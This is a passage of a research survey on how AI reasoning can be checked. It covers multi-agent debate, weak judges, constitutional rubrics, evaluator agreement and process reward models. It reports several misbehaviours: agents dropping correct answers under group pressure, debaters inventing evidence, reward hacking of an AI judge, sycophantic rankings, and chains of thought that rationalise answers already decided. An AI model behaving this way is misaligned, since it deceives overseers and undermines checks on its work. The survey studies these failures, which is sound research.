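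The second row matters more for anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability. All three agents gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases, whether or not it was right. In debates that Batra and colleagues ran for twelve rounds, 94–99% of the groups that had disagreed at first ended unanimous, compared with about 36% after reflection. The effective number of checkers (how many independent ones would provide the same information) fell from three to between 1.02 and 1.07.

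To find out when an agent settles on a new answer, Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent had changed its answer. They cut each one off after the agent had read the round's message but before it had written any reasoning, and forced an answer. For Qwen, the forced answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of changes during debate and 22.3% during reflection. The gap was almost the same when neutral filler replaced the reasoning, so it does not depend on how much text comes before the answer. In most of Qwen's changes during debate, then, the chain of thought justified an answer the model had already settled on, although the transcript would look as if the agent had changed its answer by working through the objections.

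Batra and colleagues removed either the answer or the reasoning from the other agents' messages and found that the reasoning accounted for 69% of the influence on Qwen. Choi's assumption that agents only count answers is therefore false for this model. If agents respond to arguments but accuracy still barely rises, right arguments probably persuade them only slightly more often than wrong ones.

The same text also had much more influence when the prompt presented it as the agent's own earlier answer. Describing another agent as having a strong track record swayed all three models, and more than describing it as a professor did, although the agents had no evidence for either description.

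### How groups go wrong

Debate did no better with larger groups in *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026). Ten copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters debated difficult mathematics and exam questions for three rounds, while ten control copies each reviewed only their own work. Self-review scored higher in all six combinations of model and test, though the differences for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-review.

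Bertalanič and Fortuna added a control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. On the mathematics set, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.2% after reading irrelevant reasoning and 58.8% after reading relevant reasoning. Some of the irrelevant text may have contained useful arithmetic, but the result suggests that the relevant arguments helped little, if at all.

The worst case was Ministral-3-8B on the same set. A single agent scored 24.7%, ten self-reviewing agents 48.3% and ten debating agents 20.7%. An agent with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others. At least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, so most of the loss happened when the agents chose between answers. The set-up may have put debate at a disadvantage, since each agent saw at most 140 tokens of another's reasoning and could not check the steps it did not see.

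Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65% of them, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17%, the right answer had come up during the debate but was not selected at the end. In the rest, a correct agent gave in to the group or the discussion degenerated. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how many errors debate corrected. In the benchmark's main results, Du's form of debate beat a vote over five answers on four of five text models, with average gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points. An adversarial form, in which one agent must oppose the other, did much worse, and Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 51.0% to 38.2%.

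Mixing models of different ability does not reliably help either. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and compared a vote before the debate with a vote after it. Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups, but raised it on GSM8K in six. The group of two Llamas and one Mistral lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on every test, even though the stronger model had the majority. A group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU.

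Across these debates, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the opposite of what *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reliably reduce the changes from right to wrong.

### Would stronger models debate better?

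Nearly all of this evidence comes from small or old models. GPT-3.5 dates from the start of the ChatGPT era, GPT-4o mini from 2024, and most of the open models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Batra and colleagues used recent but small models because they needed access to the models' internals. An agent that cannot tell a good argument from a bad one gains little from reading both, and stronger models may be better at telling them apart.

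Some evidence suggests that debate works better with larger models. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, 8-billion-parameter models did better by voting, while models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better by debating to a consensus. But when Choi and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting still did as well as debate on both tests they tried.

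In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used the strongest model in any of these panels, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three copies, acting as sceptic, advocate and domain expert, judged whether a supplied text supports a claim. Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above to 4.4 points below that of a single GPT-5 mini. Because the single judge was a different model, these figures cannot isolate the effect of debate. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model as the single judge, the panel's 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

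Ji's comparison of the rounds does not depend on which single judge is chosen. Second-round arguments were mostly close to the agents' first-round arguments on a measure of semantic similarity. All three agents had the same evidence and training, so they had little new information to exchange. Rewriting the roles' prompts did not remove the problem, since 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version.

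### Debating before a judge

In the debates described so far, the debaters' own final answers decide the outcome, so an agent that gives in to a bad argument directly damages the result. In an older form of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 with a human judge in mind, a separate judge decides and the debaters do not have to agree. The judge may be weaker than the debaters, and the hope is that their arguments will let the judge check one claim instead of assessing a whole solution.

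How well debate works depends on the goal the debaters are given. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models decide whether an answer from GPT-4 contained a mistake, and compared three sets of instructions. Their main score, F2, combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight.

In the competitive version, each debater had to defend an assigned verdict, so one of them was always arguing for the wrong side. With GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 as debaters, the score was 24.9, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4o mini alone. The transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims. The rules do not prevent this. In game-theoretic terms, a debater who gains only by winning has no reason to be informative, and one stable outcome is that the debaters' messages carry no information about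 the truth. A real judge may still believe those messages, although a perfectly rational one would ignore them.

In the consensus-seeking version, the debaters tried to agree, and a strong model paired with a weaker one tended to drop correct objections. In the collaborative version, debaters were asked to add what the other had missed, concede valid points and support their claims with quotations, which a program checked against the text. This version scored highest of the debate formats for every pair of models. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B together scored 2.1 to 2.6 points above the better of the two alone. Collaborative debate also beat repeated sampling from one model with the same number of tokens, and it beat a vote over many samples from both models, which contradicts the claim that debate never beats a vote.

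The advantage is modest, though. Paired with the much weaker Mistral Small, GPT-4o mini scored 79.4, less than its 81.0 alone. F2 also gives little weight to false rejections. If six in ten answers contain a mistake, a checker that flags every answer scores 88. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, GPT-4o mini rose only from 74.9 to 76.3 when paired with Llama. Chen and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate is at least as good as the other two, but the proof assumes that the debaters aim to inform the judge, and prompting them to do so doesn't guarantee that they will.

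### When a weak judge gains

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports much larger gains. A strong model wrote a program or tried to solve a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it acted as the critic. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither model had to argue against its own assessment. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge saw only the first model's defense of its own solution.

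The gains below are in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns, taken from the team's own account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the work itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
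|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, unlike the others, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to test.

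One programming task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejected a request only when s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so a tree with three nodes cannot have a sum of 3. The judge worked through that case, confirmed that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program without needing to solve the task itself.

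In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote in a table of checks that the program had a special rule for n = 0, which it did not, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Where debate helped, it mostly reduced false acceptances, and nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged. The useful part was therefore a single criticism of one solution, checked by a judge, which is closer to the critics in the previous section than to Du's rounds of discussion. Five pairings are too few to show that the two conditions hold generally. Part of the Qwen gain also came from a prompt that made the consultancy judge too suspicious, although a smaller gain remained with a simpler prompt. Consultancy is also a weaker baseline than the controls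 earlier in this section, because the comparison did not include a vote among several independent verdicts.

Rebuttals may matter more when the judge's verdicts are used to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned from an AI judge's verdicts, so training could reward answers that fooled the judge. When the judge was deliberately weakened, letting the first debater reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

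Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles because a program can establish the ground truth. Mathematics marked by its final answer suited debate less well because, in pilot debates, models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. A critic could then correctly attack the reasoning and still lead the judge to the wrong verdict on the answer. The team next plans to mark mathematics against a rubric of specific criteria, so that debaters can argue about each criterion, and the judge can check it, as a separate claim.

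## What can an evaluator with a written constitution check?

A written constitution defines in advance what counts as a serious fault, which an evaluator without criteria must decide each time it reads a solution. Developers first used constitutions to make chatbots less harmful. Most of the evidence still comes from that use, although the same method can be applied to a chain of thought.

### Constitutional AI in two phases

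The aim of Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was to train a harmless assistant without any human labels marking harmful answers. People supplied only the principles. The critique phase of the training has four steps:

1. The model answers a request. If a user wants to read a partner's private messages, it might explain how.
2. The model criticises its own answer against a principle. If the principle is about privacy, the criticism might be that the answer helps one person to spy on another.
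3. The model rewrites the answer to meet the criticism.
4. Developers fine-tune the original model on the rewritten answers, so that it learns to give such answers straight away.

In the comparison phase, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same request, and a model picks the better one according to the principles. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and its score is the reward used to train the assistant. Anthropic calls this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, because a model makes the comparisons that human raters made for ChatGPT.

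In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) count 58 early principles and trace them to sources as different as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service.

In the critique phase, the model criticises its own output. This can work for harmful answers, because a model that would give one can often recognise it as harmful when shown a relevant principle. Self-critique is less promising for errors of reasoning. A model that relied on a false lemma when writing a proof will probably rely on it again when reviewing the proof, whatever principle it is given.

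### A separate evaluator

A different model may identify the lemma as false. The effect of the evaluator's own mistakes depends on whether it judges answers during training or during use. In training, its verdicts become the reward, so the solver can learn to make any error that the evaluator regularly misses. During use, a missed error spoils one answer, and the developer can rewrite a principle or replace the evaluator without retraining the solver. However, checking during use requires extra computation for every answer.

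*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a constitution while the model is in use. The model first answers with the principles in its prompt, then scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, it writes a critique and revises the answer. It keeps an answer that scores at least 3 on every principle, which saves computation and avoids spoiling good answers. Bell and colleagues report that the method made serious violations, which were already rare, less frequent. They think it works because models are better at spotting a violation in a finished answer than at avoiding it while writing. Reflect uses one model throughout, so it is a form of self-review, but another model could do the scoring.

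In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had a model from each company answer test prompts and then judge its own answers against that company's published rules. Anthropic's model passed 81.6% of its own answers, OpenAI's passed 75.9% and Google's passed 64%. This is some evidence that judging can turn up apparent violations that a model did not avoid when writing, even without a second model. The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. The gap between companies also means little, because Google's rules date from 2022 and came from an earlier chatbot, Sparrow.

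### From a constitution to 329 criteria

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is a long prose document about how its model Claude should behave. An evaluator could read all of it and return one verdict, but nobody could then tell which consideration had decided the matter. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, therefore turned the document into a rubric of 329 items, each with its own score. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted them. Every item contains a definition of one behaviour, a scoring scale, the passage it comes from and notes for the grader. Gaebler and colleagues set four requirements:

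| Requirement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The items include all the behaviour that matters | Accuracy and clarity have items even in an experiment on political slant |
| Coherence | Each item measures one behaviour | Left-wing and right-wing arguments get separate scores |
| Monotonicity | A higher score always means more of the behaviour | "Too harsh" and "too soft" are two items, not two ends of one scale |
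| Judgeability | The evaluator can score the item from what it sees | A factual answer loses nothing for offering no criticism when none is called for |

One item covers how Claude responds to clever arguments for crossing an absolute limit, such as helping with a weapon of mass destruction. It is much easier to score than "be firm" because it describes the behavior that earns each score. Claude scores 0 if it holds firm, even if it admits that it cannot rebut the argument. It scores 1 if it wavers, for instance by saying that a stronger argument might succeed, and 2 if it treats the argument as possibly decisive.

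To find unclear items, the researchers had a small model score the same responses repeatedly, and other models then rewrote the items whose scores varied. Gaebler and colleagues still left out deliberate underperformance because a single poor answer does not show whether the model could have done better. Sycophancy here means bending a judgment towards what the user wants to hear. To check for it, the evaluator needs a fresh answer to the same request without the user's opinion, to see whether the judgment changes.

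For their experiments, Gaebler and colleagues kept 89 items and combined them into a reward:

reward = sum over all items of (weight × score).

To set the weights, the researchers gave a model the whole constitution, had it rank several responses, and fitted the weights that best predicted its rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning that its rankings favoured sycophantic responses even though the constitution in its prompt discourages them. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers could see this fault in Gemma's judging and add a penalty because the items were separate. A single overall verdict would have hidden it. Training with the penalty made the models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user had said they liked it.

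Some of those texts were mathematical solutions, so the same fault could affect a checker of reasoning. But the experiment measured only whether the rating changed, not whether it was right. The evaluator was also the model that the researchers were training, so it is a weak example of an external check.

### A principle applied to an argument

Principles about reasoning can go through the same process. Take the principle "State every assumption used" and this question. Last year, bus line A was late on 10% of days and line B on 20%. On what share of days next year will both be late? A solver writes:

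1. Line A is late on 10% of days and line B on 20%.
2. So both are late on 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of days.

A competent evaluator would reject step 2. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if delays on the two lines are independent. That assumption is missing from the solution, and it is doubtful because snow that delays one bus will probably delay the other. If line B is late whenever line A is, the right figure is 10%.

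The multiplication is correct, so a checker that tested only the arithmetic would pass the solution. Under the principle, the evaluator looks for unstated assumptions, but it has to recognise that the multiplication depends on independence. Otherwise it will find no unstated assumptions and accept the answer.

Suppose the solver adds "assuming that the delays are independent". The solution then follows the principle more closely but still gives the same doubtful 2%. Catching this problem would require another principle, such as "Give a reason for every assumption", and an evaluator with background knowledge of buses and snow.

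The phrase "every assumption" is also vague. The solution assumes that next year will resemble last year, which one evaluator might flag and another might find too obvious to mention. A developer could replace the principle with two items, "multiplies probabilities without stating independence" and "applies past rates to the future without saying so". Evaluators would probably agree more often on these, but the rubric would cover only the assumptions its writer thought of. If the two bus companies defined "late" differently, the solution could avoid both faults and still be wrong.

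### Criteria for chains of thought

Most rubrics are for finished answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes these from rubrics for intermediate steps, which are meant to catch right answers with faulty reasoning, as in the explanation of the violin mute.

Writing criteria by hand for every question would take far too long. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the solver writes them while it trains on mathematics. The solver produces eight solutions to a question. With a different prompt, the same model reads a solution and writes 5 to 15 criteria for judging the reasoning, with positive points for merits and negative points for flaws. A separate evaluator then marks whether each solution meets each criterion. A person can read these criteria, unlike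 the standard that a process reward model learns from labelled steps.

A criterion counts only if some solutions meet it and others do not, and if meeting it goes with a right answer (a correlation above 0.2 across the eight solutions). The solver's reward is then

reward = answer score (1 if right, −1 if wrong) + rubric score (from 0 to 1).

The model also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that count. A criterion stops counting once every solution meets it, so this reward pushes the model to keep writing new ones.

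The method raised average accuracy over seven tests by about 1.3 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.9 points for one with 4 billion, compared with training on final answers alone. The larger model's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 AIME competition, a gain of less than one of its 30 problems, and fell from 38.3% to 36.5% on a set of medical questions.

In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues removed the answer score and rewarded only the reasoning. The solver still improved, but it did not improve with random rewards, so the criteria carry some information about good reasoning. The training still depended on ground truth, however, because correct answers were used to decide which criteria counted. This also limits the method to questions with checkable answers, where a check on the reasoning is least needed.

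A correlation over eight solutions is weak evidence that a criterion matters. If four of the eight are right and four meet some criterion unrelated to correctness, three or four of the right solutions will meet it by chance about 24% of the time, and the criterion will count. When the verdicts are used as a training signal, these accidents may largely cancel out over thousands of questions, but readers should treat a single verdict with caution.

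Sheng and colleagues give an example of a criterion that comes close to an error without identifying it. A solver was asked how many years after 2013 and before 10000 consist of four consecutive digits in any order, as 2013 does. It answered 131 instead of 149 because, for the digits 0 to 3 and the digits 1 to 4, it counted only the years beginning with 2 and left out 18 that begin with 3 or 4. The relevant criterion took off points for listing cases by hand instead of using a formula. Listing by hand may well have made the mistake more likely, but a correct solution that listed every case would have lost the same points. A critic that pointed out a missing year, such as 3012, would have been more useful.

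The evaluator in this system is only partly separate from the solver. Both started as Qwen3 base models, and Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned both on the output of the same larger model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking.

### How much of the evidence is about reasoning?

As far as these studies show, an evaluator with a written constitution can check very little of a model's reasoning. Only the study by Sheng and colleagues applies written criteria to chains of thought, and it measures how well the trained solver answers, not how many false steps the evaluator catches. None of the studies reports how often a constitutional evaluator accepts faulty reasoning. The rest of the evidence concerns norms of conduct, such as when to refuse, how to handle political topics and when to add a warning.

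The conduct studies that measured mathematics did so to check for side effects. Bell and colleagues found no significant change on GSM8K. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a small model for safety, and its GSM8K score rose from 46.0% to 49.2% with the full 58 principles and to 48.4% with a selection of 15. Neither result shows whether an evaluator can find a wrong step.

DeepSeek's proof critic is closer to a direct test of a written constitution because it applied a written scale, but its success came partly from training on mathematicians' scores.

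The conduct studies are still useful for judging whether an evaluator's verdict depends on the principle it was given, which matters for reasoning too.

### Does the principle make a difference?

Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 examples by hand, an average of five for each of ten principles. Each example had a user's question, a response that followed the principle and one that did not. Llama-3-8B had to choose between the two responses, once in each order. It chose correctly 90.0% of the time. The researchers then paired each question with the nine other principles, and the model still chose the same response 77.1% of the time.

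Chance is 50%, so even with a principle meant for another question, the model got about two thirds of the way from chance to its best result. Kyrychenko and colleagues explain this mainly by overlap, since many principles also applied to questions written for others. This is plausible, because a principle about respect, for example, could favour the same response as one about avoiding insults. The intended responses may also have been better, so that the model would have chosen most of them without any principle. A run with no principle would have helped to separate these explanations. Still, 90% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 13 points of it depended on having the matching principle. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may well follow principles more closely.

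The wording of a principle may also matter. Across 185 principles, the odds that the model's choice matched a human preference were 27% higher for positively worded principles ("most reliable") than for negatively worded ones ("least aggressive"). The two groups also differed in content, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

An evaluator can also follow the wording too closely. Under one of OpenAI's rules, its models were to try to prevent imminent physical harm but give only a disclaimer and general advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that the judges marked answers as failing for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. They think the judges followed the wording of a badly written rule at the expense of its purpose.

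### Three evaluators and 5,000 responses

If a written document settled what counts as a fault, competent evaluators who read it should mostly agree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, tested this with OpenAI's model specification, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. They wrote requests that put two values in conflict. In one, a user about to meet the board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. OpenAI models answered the requests, and three evaluators from different companies read the full specification and judged each response. The table shows the share of responses that each evaluator flagged as a violation or as unclear, and how often each pair of evaluators gave the same verdict.

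| Evaluator | Flagged | Agreed with Claude 4 Sonnet | Agreed with o3 | Agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% | – | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| o3 | 35.5% | 67.5% | – | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 72.4% | 76.8% | – |

Agreement of around 70% sounds fairly high, but evaluators who flagged responses at random would also agree quite often. Fleiss' kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

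kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three pairs of evaluators agreed on 72.2% of responses on average. They flagged 40% of responses on average, so two evaluators flagging at random at that rate would both flag a response 16% of the time and both pass it 36% of the time, agreeing 52% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.722 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which is less than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

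The pairwise figures also imply that all three gave the same verdict on only about 58% of the responses. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests, since the ones used here were meant to be hard.

Different levels of strictness explain only part of the disagreement. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged and then some more, the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of responses. They disagreed on 32.5%, so each must have flagged many responses that the other passed. (o3 flagged the fewest and was judging its own family's answers, which might suggest leniency, but Gemini flagged almost as few.)

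### Vague principles, weak evaluators or useful diversity?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the specification rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 passed the response because it contained no false statements, but Claude flagged it as misleading because it left out two well-established theories. In another case, a user asked how a bank assesses loans. Claude passed the answer as educational, while o3 flagged it for lacking a warning that it was not professional financial advice. The specification does not clearly settle either case, so a more precise rule should reduce such disagreements.

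Vagueness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers' own reading is also a judgment and they give no count. If every response had one right verdict, the three evaluators would be wrong at least 14% of the time on average, since at least one is wrong whenever they split. It is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from such errors, and questions of conduct may have no agreed verdict to measure them against.

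With reasoning there usually is one, which makes the causes easier to tell apart. Suppose two evaluators disagree about the bus solution. If they disagree over whether "next year will resemble last year" needs stating, the principle is vague and the developer should rewrite it. If one evaluator passes the solution because it does not know that the multiplication requires independence, the evaluator is weak, and a clearer principle will help only if it supplies the missing knowledge. But if one flags the missing independence assumption and the other flags the two definitions of "late", both are right, and their disagreement is useful because together they find more faults than either does alone.

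The curriculum case is also somewhat useful in this way. There, o3 checked whether each statement was true and Claude checked whether anything important was missing, and a good review of an argument needs both checks.

A majority vote discards this kind of information. Zhang and colleagues took the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most and counted those where all five models' answers were at fault. The share was 9.7% by majority vote of the evaluators and 49.4% when one evaluator's objection was enough. The majority vote may miss real faults that only one evaluator noticed, and the looser rule probably lets in many false alarms. For reasoning, it is better to check each objection separately, as OSVerify does with possible errors in a proof, because an evaluator that points out the missing independence assumption is right even if the other two passed the solution.

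## How does a process reward model score each step?

A constitutional evaluator works from principles that somebody has written down. A process reward model (PRM) learns to tell good steps from bad ones by training on many thousands of steps that already carry labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the score as

score of step t = PRM(problem, steps 1 to t − 1, step t).

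An outcome reward model (ORM) returns a single number, the probability that the final answer is right:

score of the solution = ORM(problem, whole solution).

A PRM's score for a step never depends on later steps, so a PRM can also score an unfinished solution.

Developers usually build a PRM from an ordinary language model. One common way is to replace the part that predicts the next token with a small part that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and to read that number at the end of each step. Training compares each score r with the step's label y, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and adjusts the model to reduce

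loss = −[y × log r + (1 − y) × log(1 − r)],

summed over all steps. The baker's second step, 96 − 60 = 46, would have a label of 0. Scoring it 0.05 adds only 0.05 to the loss, while scoring it 0.90 adds 2.30.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which step scores exposed an error that a single score for the whole solution missed. A Hungarian exam question concerned a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by the same amount d each time. One solution gave the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d, and its final answer was wrong. The outcome reward model (ORM) scored this solution 0.84 and a correct one 0.73. The process reward model (PRM) scored the faulty sum 0.53 and a later step that relied on it 0.38, so it ranked the two solutions correctly and showed where the error began.

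### What counts as a good step?

The formula does not specify what the label means. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had never formally defined a correct step, and proposes two rules: if every step is correct, the answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the answer is wrong. The second rule fails for solutions like the one about the violin mute, which reached the right answer through a false explanation.

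In practice, developers use several definitions, and they disagree about the baker's third step. The figures in the last row are invented for illustration.

| What the label records | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 60 = 46 | 46 ÷ 2 = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the step is right, given the lines before it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether all steps so far are right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of continuations from here that reach 18 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0 |

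The last row is a forecast. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that makes such forecasts a value model and argues that a PRM should judge the current step instead.

### The first human labels

PRMs date back to a 2022 DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked people to read solutions to GSM8K problems and mark the first major mistake, defined as a step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. All steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

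The solver then generated 96 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model helped to choose one. The final answer was wrong on 14.1% of problems with the PRM and 14.8% with an ORM. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step with the PRM, 4.4% with the ORM and 11.4% with a majority vote. These last three figures are rough, and the PRM's 3.5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one or both raters had to identify the error.

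The PRM had little advantage over the ORM, probably because the ORM had also learned to check steps. The ORM's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer, but they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Their best system used an ORM and cut the share of right answers with a wrong step from 14.0% in earlier work to 3.4%.

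*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. People marked each step positive, neutral or negative, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. In most of the work, they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

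To use labellers' time well, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. A solver built from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The PRM picked one with the right final answer 78.2% of the time, well ahead of an ORM and a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM picked a correct final answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the vote.

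The PRM and the ORM had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller test that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, and the PRM again did better. Together with Uesato's results, this suggests that step labels help when there are many of them and the problems are hard. The 78.2% result is long out of date, but developers were still training on PRM800K in 2026.

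Human labels are expensive and contain errors. Lightman and colleagues hired only labelers who agreed with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of test questions. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) infer from this threshold that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. That is probably too pessimistic, since 75% was the minimum for hiring and OpenAI later removed labelers whose work got worse, but the true error rate is unknown. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous.

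### Sampling continuations

Wang and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a model that finishes incomplete solutions, which they call a completer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it, have the completer finish it N times, and compare the results with the known answer. This gives two possible labels:

soft label = number of continuations that reach the right answer / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0.

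If 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The soft label is only an estimate of the true success rate. If that rate is 75%, another eight continuations would give 0.75 again only 31% of the time.

This method's main fault is that it gives a wrong step a good label when the completer recovers from the mistake. Suppose the completer notices in one continuation out of ten that 96 − 60 is 36 and corrects the baker's sum. The chance that it does so in at least one of eight continuations is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the wrong step would get a hard label of 1 more often than not. With four continuations the chance is 34%. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more.

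A correct step can also get the wrong label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases, and the step gets a hard label of 0.

A stronger completer reduces the second fault but can make the first one worse, because it may recover from more wrong steps. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, but their models were from 2023 and probably seldom corrected themselves. *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for questions about images, keeps only the labels that a weak and a strong completer agree on. A PRM trained on 5,000 solutions filtered this way did almost as well as one trained on 300,000 unfiltered solutions.

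### Other sources of labels

A developer can also ask another model to judge each step directly. The judge does not need to finish the solution, so it can mark 96 − 60 = 46 as wrong even if a solver would have corrected it later. But as with DeepSeek's proof critic, an error the judge misses enters the training data labeled as correct.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared PRMs trained on human, judge or sampled labels. The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding the first wrong step, and the one trained on sampled labels was worst, even though there were only 264,000 human-labeled examples and 860,000 of each other kind. They then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the sampling agreed on where the error was. A PRM trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter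 helps because the two methods tend to fail differently, but it cannot catch an error that the judge overlooks and the completer recovers from.

Training a process reward model (PRM) on final answers alone takes far fewer labels, since one label covers a whole solution, but it is hard to tell which step caused a wrong answer. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the PRM estimates at each step the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Training combines these estimates into one number and compares it with a label for whether the final answer was wrong.

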